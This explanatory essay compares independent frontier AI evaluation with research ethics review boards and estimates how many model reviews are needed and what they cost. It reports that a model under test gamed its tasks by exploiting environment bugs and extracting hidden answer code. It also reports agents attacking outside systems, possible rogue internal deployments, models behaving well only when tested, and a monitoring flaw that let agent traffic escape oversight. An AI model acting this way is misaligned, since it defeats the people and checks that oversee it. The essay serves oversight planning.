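# Can independent AI evaluators keep up? Evaluation capacity and the lessons of research ethics review

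## What AI evaluators and ethics review boards do

In third-party AI evaluation, an outside organisation (the evaluator) tests or inspects an AI model or the company that trains it (the developer). The developer neither owns nor controls the evaluator. Most evaluations cover frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability of their time. Evaluators include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and nonprofits such as METR, which mainly measures how well models carry out long technical tasks on their own.

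Research on people has had a comparable system for about fifty years. In the United States, most studies with human participants cannot begin until an institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people, has approved the written plan. In both systems, a small number of qualified people review a growing amount of other people's work. IRBs have existed far longer than AI evaluators, so their history of backlogs and reorganisations may be useful to anyone planning AI evaluation, although the two jobs are less alike than they sound when both are called "review", which limits how much of that history applies.

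### From the developer's invitation to the published report

Only the developer can give an evaluator access to an unreleased model, and the two sides first sign an agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts, which require outside testers to accept a non-disclosure agreement and get written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work the evaluator produces by using them, so the evaluator's own results start out confidential.

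Evaluators can begin preparing well before they get access to a model. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates the institute's change of name in February 2025, describes how staff write down their methods, baselines and scoring rules, and even draft the report, then put all of it through internal review before they touch the model. They leave only details such as the final prompts until later. They prepare early because there may be little time for quality checks later if the model is close to release.

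The next stage is testing, which METR (2026) described in some detail in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of the model, and to a "railfree" version, through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer), and it received a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire.

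METR ran the model on its suite of software tasks to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. In many runs the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed; in one it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these numbers robust, so it based its most important judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

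The last step is to publish a report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR informally understood this as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it, but it told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Anthropic has a similar review process. For its model Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final version in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. METR's observations dated from 23 September, and it published them on its own website on 9 November. By then it had finished a deeper study of Anthropic, and it referred readers to that study for its broader view.

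The time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the model's release can be as short as four weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, reports that METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model six days later.

### Interface tests, document reviews and embedded staff

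The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation was an interface test, in which the evaluator sends the model tasks from outside and studies its responses. Even in such tests, the evaluator relies on the developer for information. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, its main evidence was information from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee) and its own knowledge of earlier models. METR supplemented this evidence with its own tests over 10 business days of API access.

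In a second kind of evaluation, the evaluator reviews the developer's own risk report, which explains what dangers its models pose and why the developer considers them acceptable. The evaluator checks whether the evidence supports that conclusion. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and much other non-public data, and kept the right to redact. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Testing the models through an interface alone would be very unlikely to lead to this disagreement, which is about how Anthropic applied its own threshold to its evidence.

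Reviewing documents also makes sense when repeating the work is impractical. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure for such experiments, so OpenAI had outside assessors criticise its methods over several weeks and changed the procedure in response.

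METR has extended the approach from single documents to whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies decided what non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public version, and the companies had no right to approve it. METR found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

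The public often cannot follow the reasoning behind a document review, which is the method's weak point. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

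Embedded evaluators go further by working inside the developer, with access to internal systems, records and employees. The evaluator Apollo Research argues for this approach in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public gets it, so a test shortly before release comes too late. Many also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and testing the finished model misses most of these. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol supports the argument. METR worried that future models might learn to evade monitoring, and considered this impossible to rule out without deep access to internal systems. Embedded evaluation is still at an early stage. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations in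 November 2026. One of the four, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, warned in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

Any of these evaluations can fall well short of an audit. An auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "audit" for rigorous checks made with deep, secure access to non-public information. METR's tests often have a more modest aim. In its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said it had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. AISI thought, in its early lessons, that the science was too new for evaluations to certify a system as safe.

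### A study's path through an IRB

Suppose a physician at a university wants to test a new drug for high blood pressure. She writes a protocol, the plan of the study, and submits it to the IRB with the consent form and other documents. The board's office staff usually first check that the file is complete, return it if it has obvious gaps, and sort the study by risk, because low-risk studies can get a shorter review. Her study involves an investigational drug, so it goes to the full board.

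The rules for the board's review are set out in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. A majority of the members must convene, including at least one who is not a scientist, and nobody may review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The members ask whether the study keeps risks to participants as low as it can, whether people will learn enough to decide about taking part, and whether the researchers will select them fairly and not just because they are easy to reach. The board can then approve the protocol, reject it or require changes, such as a plainer consent form and an extra safety test. If it requires changes, the physician must revise the protocol and get the board's approval before she can enrol anyone.

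After approval, the physician must report unanticipated problems to the board and submit any changes to the protocol for its approval. The board reviews the whole study again at least once a year while it runs, and it can suspend or withdraw its approval. If the trial has several sites, a single IRB may review it for all of them.

This system grew out of a syphilis study that the US Public Health Service began with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama in 1932. The study enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with syphilis and some without, to record the natural course of the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men with syphilis, and the study continued until the Associated Press exposed it in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions seeking federal health research money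 to set up review boards. The act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out the principles behind the boards' work: respect for persons, beneficence (protecting people from harm and weighing benefits against risks) and justice in who bears the burdens of research. In 1991 the health department and other federal agencies adopted a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule. The Food and Drug Administration has separate but similar rules for trials of the products it regulates.

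### How far the comparison holds

AI evaluators and IRBs both judge other people's work before it goes ahead, relying largely on material those people have prepared. Both also need people who are hard to find. An IRB must have members from varied backgrounds who are competent to review the protocols it receives. An AI evaluator needs specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity or biology who also know how to get the most out of a model and whom developers will trust with their secrets.

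Both also work under time pressure, but delays affect different people. A researcher cannot enrol patients until an IRB approves her protocol, so a slow board holds up her study. When federal agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017, they aimed partly to reduce the administrative burden on boards and investigators. In most AI evaluations, the developer does not have to wait. If the evaluator is slow, the developer releases the model anyway, and the findings arrive too late to inform that decision.

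That difference comes from the IRB's power to refuse, which most AI evaluators lack. METR wrote that the public should not mistake its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation for robust formal oversight. In the four-company exercise, any company being evaluated could withdraw silently, for any reason, before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR added that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. An IRB may also feel pressure from its own institution, but the researcher cannot call off the review and continue the study.

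IRBs and AI evaluators also review different kinds of things. An IRB's members read a written protocol, which stays the same until someone asks to amend it, and they do not run the experiment themselves. An AI evaluator mostly has to run experiments, which can fail as METR's time-horizon measurement did, on a system the developer keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The hours an IRB spends on each protocol are therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to test a model. IRBs' experience with queues, or with sharing one review among many institutions, seems more likely to apply to AI evaluation, because those problems depend less on what is being reviewed.

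IRBs exist to protect the participants in a study, whereas AI evaluators mostly look for harm to the wider public. Under the Common Rule, a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks it weighs. AISI's priorities included testing whether models could help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, whose victims would be people who had never used the model. An IRB can ask whether volunteers understand and accept a risk, but an AI evaluator cannot ask the whole public and has to estimate the danger without that information.

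### Proposals to use the IRB model for AI

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving universities, funders and other research institutions a power that evaluators lack: a binding veto over the transfer and deployment of AI research when there is a credible risk of military or surveillance misuse. It cites IRBs, nuclear non-proliferation and export controls as proof that vetoes work. The paper argues that existing AI ethics substitutes documentation for decisions, and that responsibility is spread across researchers, universities, funders and procurement offices until nobody has both the authority and the duty to stop anything.

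Sahoo and colleagues back this with a small model. If n actors share responsibility equally, and coordination holds with probability α for each actor after the first, the enforceable part of that responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/n. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the enforceable part is about 13%. They assume that it is 100% with a veto, so the model illustrates their argument without adding evidence for it. IRBs are also a looser precedent than they suggest. Their veto would apply to later use and leave inquiry and publication alone, while an IRB controls the inquiry itself and has little say over what anyone does with the results. GAO also found that the federal agencies responsible for IRBs had never assessed how effectively the boards protect participants. Sahoo and colleagues concede that hostile actors could capture a veto body, and they call for studies of real veto decisions.

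An earlier article, *Governing AI-driven health research* (2021), is more cautious about the boards themselves. It treats IRBs as the familiar model people turn to for overseeing health research that uses AI, examines the difficulties the boards face in industry and universities, and recommends ways to adapt them. Its subject is narrower, since reviewing a medical study that uses AI is still part of a board's traditional job, but it finds that the model needs changing even for that work.

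Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, take their examples from other fields: financial auditors, penetration testers (who attack a company's computer systems with its permission) and product-testing laboratories. They propose a supervisory body for AI auditors that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. To get developers to take part, they recommend clearer insurance rules and audit requirements in government purchasing. Their recommendations do not include a veto for auditors.

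## Counting the models that need outside review

Anyone planning evaluation capacity first needs to know how many cases will arrive. IRBs can count submissions because each study has a protocol, which counts as one case. AI evaluators have no equally obvious unit to count. They can examine a company, a line of related models, a single release, an unfinished version of a model or a product built on a model. This choice can change the workload more than tenfold for the same companies in the same year.

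### What counts as one case

Counting developers gives the smallest number. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the list changes slowly. METR used this unit for its October assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could not have answered that question by testing a single model, because the question is about the whole organisation. A company-level review can also cover security, monitoring and models that never reach the public. But a developer with ten releases a year counts the same as a developer with one, and the review's conclusions may not hold for the next model.

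A model family is a series of models that share a name and usually much of their design. One argument can sometimes cover many models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case about catastrophic risk from automated AI research, which applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and every less capable Anthropic model. The review needed two versions because Anthropic was revising its report. Grouping models this way is reasonable as long as the evaluator has examined the strongest one. Extending the argument to a new, stronger model in the same family is much less safe, and companies choose names for marketing reasons. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.2 separately.

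Releases are the most familiar unit. A release has a date, exposes the public to the model, and involves a decision that an evaluation can inform. The US government has used this unit too. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" 30 days before they plan to release them. But counting releases misses developers' internal use of models, which Apollo Research worries about. Developers also change models after release, and nobody has settled how large a change should count as a new case.

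Some evaluators therefore want to see checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки*, relays the news site TechCrunch's interviews with several of them. Models are getting better at recognising tests, so a finished model may behave well only while someone is evaluating it. Adam Gleave, who heads the evaluator FAR.AI, said that comparing checkpoints could show when a worrying behaviour first appeared. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research wanted to check whether a model had ever tried to undermine its own alignment training, because the public now has only the company's word on this. But examining a checkpoint reveals nothing about the safeguards around the final product, and developers can save as many or as few checkpoints as they like, so a planner has to decide how many per training run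 are worth examining before counting them.

Finally, an evaluator could count applications, the products that other companies build on a model. Much of the harm would happen in these products. A model that is harmless as a writing assistant may be dangerous as an agent with a company's passwords. But popular models have far too many applications for any specialist evaluator to review each one, and the reviews would mostly find the same flaws in the same underlying model repeatedly.

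Incidents don't fit any of these units. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, includes significant incidents of real-world harm among the things embedded evaluators should assess. METR spent part of August investigating one such incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. Nobody could have predicted that work from a release calendar, so a plan that fills every evaluator's year with scheduled releases leaves no time for it.

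### Training-compute thresholds

Whichever unit a planner picks, the count has to exclude most models, because they are too weak to need specialist review. Legislators have mostly set the cutoff by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The two common thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

For the usual kind of language model there is a simple estimate. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data): two to run the model forward and four to work out how to adjust it. So

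C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the lower threshold. In designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those.

Training compute is an especially useful measure because a developer knows it before there is a model to test. It also correlates with capability, but only loosely. Better data and algorithms get more capability from each operation, so a threshold that only frontier models met when legislators chose it will later cover ordinary ones. Training compute also leaves out much of what happens after training, such as giving the model more computing time to reason or adding software that lets it use tools.

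The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Providers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls, also used 10^26, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

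### How many models will cross the thresholds

The most detailed forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), estimates how much computing power the world will have for AI and divides it among models of different sizes, rather than extrapolating the number of models directly.

They averaged two estimates of how fast total AI compute grows, 3.4 times a year from another forecaster and 6.3 times a year from historical training data. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight of the higher one, for an average of about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

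To divide up the training compute, Kumar and Manning used data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. In those years, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest accounted for roughly 90% of the compute, and models in the next band down for about 9%. They assumed this pattern would continue. They let the largest model's share vary, mostly between 5% and 50%, then filled each size band with randomly drawn models until that band's compute was used up. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median results, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows are running totals, but the last counts only that year's new models.

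| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New, within a factor of ten of the largest so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

A fixed threshold covers more new models every year. A threshold that moves with the largest model covers about 15 every year, which would make evaluators' work much easier. But a model could then drop out of review merely because someone else had trained a bigger one, even though a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2028.

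Kumar and Manning ran their method on 2020 to 2023 and found every observed count inside the 90% intervals. This is a weak test of how far to trust these numbers, because they had taken their assumptions from much the same years.

The method's result for the end of 2024 is more encouraging. It gives 23 models above 10^25, close to Epoch AI's count of 24, although Kumar and Manning had used the data to set the size of that year's largest model. They also warn that the medians are probably too low, because the database covers only notable models.

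As of April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Six of the 30 had come out in the previous two months. At that rate, the total above 10^25 would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, higher than the median forecast but within the interval. The count tests only the first few months of the forecast, so the figures for 2026 onwards are best treated as scenarios.

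The number of models subject to legal duties will differ again. European rules do not cover models available only in China, for example, which lowers the count. Companies that substantially modify someone else's model may have duties of their own, which would raise the count. Kumar and Manning left these companies out.

### What the law requires and what developers have promised

Much less outside review is compulsory than the number of recent announcements suggests. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and the Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. But the Act lets providers do the evaluation themselves.

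The expectation that outsiders will evaluate models comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed; Meta refused. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The Code lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

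The Code has two exemptions from outside evaluation. A signatory can skip it for a given risk if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. This in effect makes the model family the unit to count, at least for minor versions. A signatory can also go without if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under this second exemption, a shortage of evaluators reduces the number of evaluations the Code requires, so low formal demand could be a symptom of too little capacity.

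California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes the extent to which they used third-party evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by reporting that. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic supported both laws and Illinois's SB 315, and The Decoder describes all three as transparency bills. Bills before Congress would go further, but none is law.

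The federal government's own testing is voluntary for companies. In May, the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August, the White House discussed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Outsiders can therefore hardly estimate how much testing the framework will involve.

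The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 has the widest backing. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board of directors. The external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, so the accord suggests counting developers and would by itself create only six cases. It adds no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as formalising self-regulation.

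The developers' own promises, made earlier that month, would require more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he heads, to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk instead proposed that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) describes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. That would add reviewers quickly, but each would compete with the company under review.

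Anthropic has partly carried out its pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. OpenAI's pilots with four organisations followed in November. No law requires either company to keep these arrangements. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

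These pledges are also hard to express as a number of reviews, because an embedded team stays in place and a planner has to count teams instead. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want each company to host several organisations across different risk areas. If five developers each had three evaluators, as Anthropic did in October, they would need 15 standing teams, not counting the work of testing other companies' models.

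### From models to reviews

Suppose five developers each release six models a year, for a total of 30 releases. According to The Decoder, Amodei wants mandatory third-party testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If each release needs a separate review in each area, that makes 120 reviews a year, or 240 if two evaluators examine each area independently.

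The real releases of 2026 give a similar picture. METR's reports and Anthropic's statements name at least five Anthropic models from the year: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.2. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that makes six releases from two developers, or 24 reviews. This is a minimum, as it leaves out every model that did not feature in those documents. If five developers each matched Anthropic's five, there would be 100 reviews. For Anthropic alone, the unit makes this much difference:

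| Unit | Cases in 2026 | Reviews in four risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 4 |
| Family, by name (Opus and Mythos) | 2 | 8 |
| Release | at least 5 | at least 20 |
| Checkpoint, assuming three per release | at least 15 | at least 60 |

Compute thresholds change the total just as much. The year-on-year increases in Kumar and Manning's median forecast give 32 new models above the European threshold of 10^25 in 2026 and 48 in 2028. With one review per model in each of four risk areas, that is 128 reviews in 2026 and 192 in 2028. In their high scenario, 105 new models would cross the threshold in 2028 and need 420 reviews. Many of these reviews would be a poor use of specialists. The median forecast has two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026, so a model just over 10^25 would have used about a hundredth of their compute.

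Raising the threshold to 10^26 cuts the work in 2026 to 17 models and 68 reviews. By 2028, however, the higher threshold covers 34 new models and requires 136 reviews, slightly more than the lower threshold does in 2026.

A high threshold can also exclude capable models from review, which workload figures don't show. In Kumar and Manning's account of 2024, no model exceeded 10^26 operations, and the largest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, used 3.8 × 10^25. An evaluator using the 10^26 threshold would have had no models to review that year, even though developers released their most capable models yet. A threshold of 10^27 would pick out about two models by the end of 2026 and miss some 22 others above 10^26, regardless of their capabilities.

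Developers prefer to decide by capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", with more of it as a model approaches a level of capability that could enable severe harm. This follows the risk more closely than compute does, and would catch a small but dangerous model. But under the Forum's approach, the developer has to measure the capability before anyone knows whether the model needs outside review. A developer that underestimates its model would therefore exempt it from that review. Compute is a crude filter, but an outsider can check it without trusting the developer's judgment of how dangerous the model is.

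## Estimating the staff, time and money one review takes

Budgeting for a given number of reviews requires an estimate of the resources each one takes, and staff time alone varies more than thirtyfold across recorded AI evaluations. The most convenient unit is the person-month, one person working full time for a month, because evaluators disclose headcounts and dates more readily than budgets.

### Staff time in recorded reviews

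The largest fixed-length case with a known headcount is one of OpenAI's November pilots. Under the plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people work inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. They are looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment and control or those of its successors. They will examine whether training encourages it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens while OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The 24 person-months cover only this one risk at one developer, and biological weapons, for instance, would need a separate review.

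Transluce's pilot is shorter, with six weeks on site from early December, and it mostly checks OpenAI's own work. Staff will review the company's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a score instead of doing the task), along with many transcripts and safety documents. Transluce doesn't say how many people it is sending. Each full-time person would add 1.4 person-months, so a team of four would take just under six person-months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a more complete assessment in early 2027, so part of the pilot's work is preparation for that.

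The METR and Goodfire pilots can be compared only by scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of both. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success), and it can set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If he is right, Goodfire's hours may not count as outside review.

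Anthropic's arrangement with METR has no announced end. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six people. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given them equipment and workspace. If all six worked there full time, they would use 72 person-months a year. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture on testing models and their safeguards and on alignment assessments. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads that work. Neither Accenture's work nor that of SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, can be added to this estimate without headcounts.

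Earlier embedded reviews were much smaller. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR reports that in October one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. Between those two reviews, two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Their account appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

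| Embedded review | People | Length | Person-months on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's monitoring (METR) | 1 | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Hugging Face incident (METR and Redwood) | 3 | 6 days | up to 0.9 |
| OpenAI's monitoring (METR and Redwood) | 2 | 3 weeks | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's alignment tests (Transluce) | not stated | 6 weeks | 1.4 per person |
| Subversion at OpenAI (Apollo Research) | 6 | 4 months | 24 |
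| Standing team at Anthropic (METR) | 6 | ongoing | 72 a year, if full time |

These figures assume 21 working days in a month and leave out preparation and writing done elsewhere, so they are minimums.

A small review can still find something important. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that the lone METR employee found at Anthropic. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' traffic, and the misclassified traffic was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. The incident investigation shows the limits of a small team. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

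Tests before release usually take less time and cover less of the company. METR had ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, so two people working throughout would have spent about one person-month. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks, and that they often share one rate-limited connection with other testers. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, which compared the model with earlier ones and with its own checkpoints. The November pilot deals with much the same danger at the same developer, but also covers training data, monitoring records and internal use.

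One release can also need several such tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long autonomous tasks, scheming and deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

The number of staff needed depends heavily on the depth of each review. The previous section's example of 120 reviews a year would need 7 full-time people if each review took 0.7 person-months, and 240 if each took 24.

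Deep reviews may already be displacing short ones. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to move staff away from pre-release testing and research, because so few organisations are qualified to do embedded work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on model evaluations from 2025 and two from 2026. METR also published summaries on Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, so the actual drop is smaller than the list suggests. Still, the drop coincided with METR spending much of 2026 on company-wide assessments and reviews of risk reports.

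### From staff time to a budget

This estimate assumes that an evaluator costs $300,000 a year, or $25,000 a month, including pay, benefits and office overheads. Planners should replace that figure with local costs. At that rate, the staff for Apollo Research's pilot would cost $600,000, and a three-week review by one person would cost about $18,000. The 15 standing teams of six in the previous section's example would cost $27 million a year.

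Funders have promised far more than that. Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, an average of at least $400 million a year combined. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Dividing these sums by the number of reviews would give a misleading price, because the money also funds research, tools and incident investigations, and METR accepts no payment from developers for its risk assessments. Still, salaries for embedded teams look affordable compared with these sums.

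Salaries are only part of the cost, and building a test can cost more than running it. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities on the exploit market, where a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. At that price, twenty tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million before any staff time. This is one company's estimate for an unusually expensive kind of test. One frontier developer dismissed the concern, saying its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but the evaluator would not know what vulnerabilities were there.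 If the model found none, the evaluator could not tell whether the model was weak or there was nothing to find.

Computing costs depend on how many tasks the model attempts, how often it tries each one and how long each attempt runs. Evaluators often don't pay these costs themselves: developers have given METR free access and tokens, and OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing. But the developer's usage caps then limit how much testing evaluators can do. Costs can rise very fast if the evaluator tries hard to bring out a model's full ability. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) points out that Anthropic had not reported results from very expensive set-ups, such as one that takes 1,000 answers and picks the most common. If one attempt costs $2, then 100 tasks cost $200 with one attempt each and $200,000 with 1,000 attempts each.

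Evaluators may also need comparison runs, in which people do the same tasks to show how hard they are. METR's time horizons depend on such runs. With 100 tasks, three people attempting each one and pay of $100 an hour, the comparison costs $240,000 if each attempt takes eight hours and $1.2 million if it takes a working week. At 270 hours, about the highest estimate METR got for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would cost $8.1 million, and each attempt would take a person nearly seven weeks. Evaluation therefore costs more as models improve and the tasks get longer, even if the price of computing falls.

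Document reviews avoid most of these costs, and the money goes to expert judgement instead. For its review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and followed up on five subjects in writing and in calls. Anthropic's report made three general claims about the model and covered nine ways it might contribute to a catastrophe. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published one listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. Each new draft takes more expert time, and the number of drafts is hard to predict.

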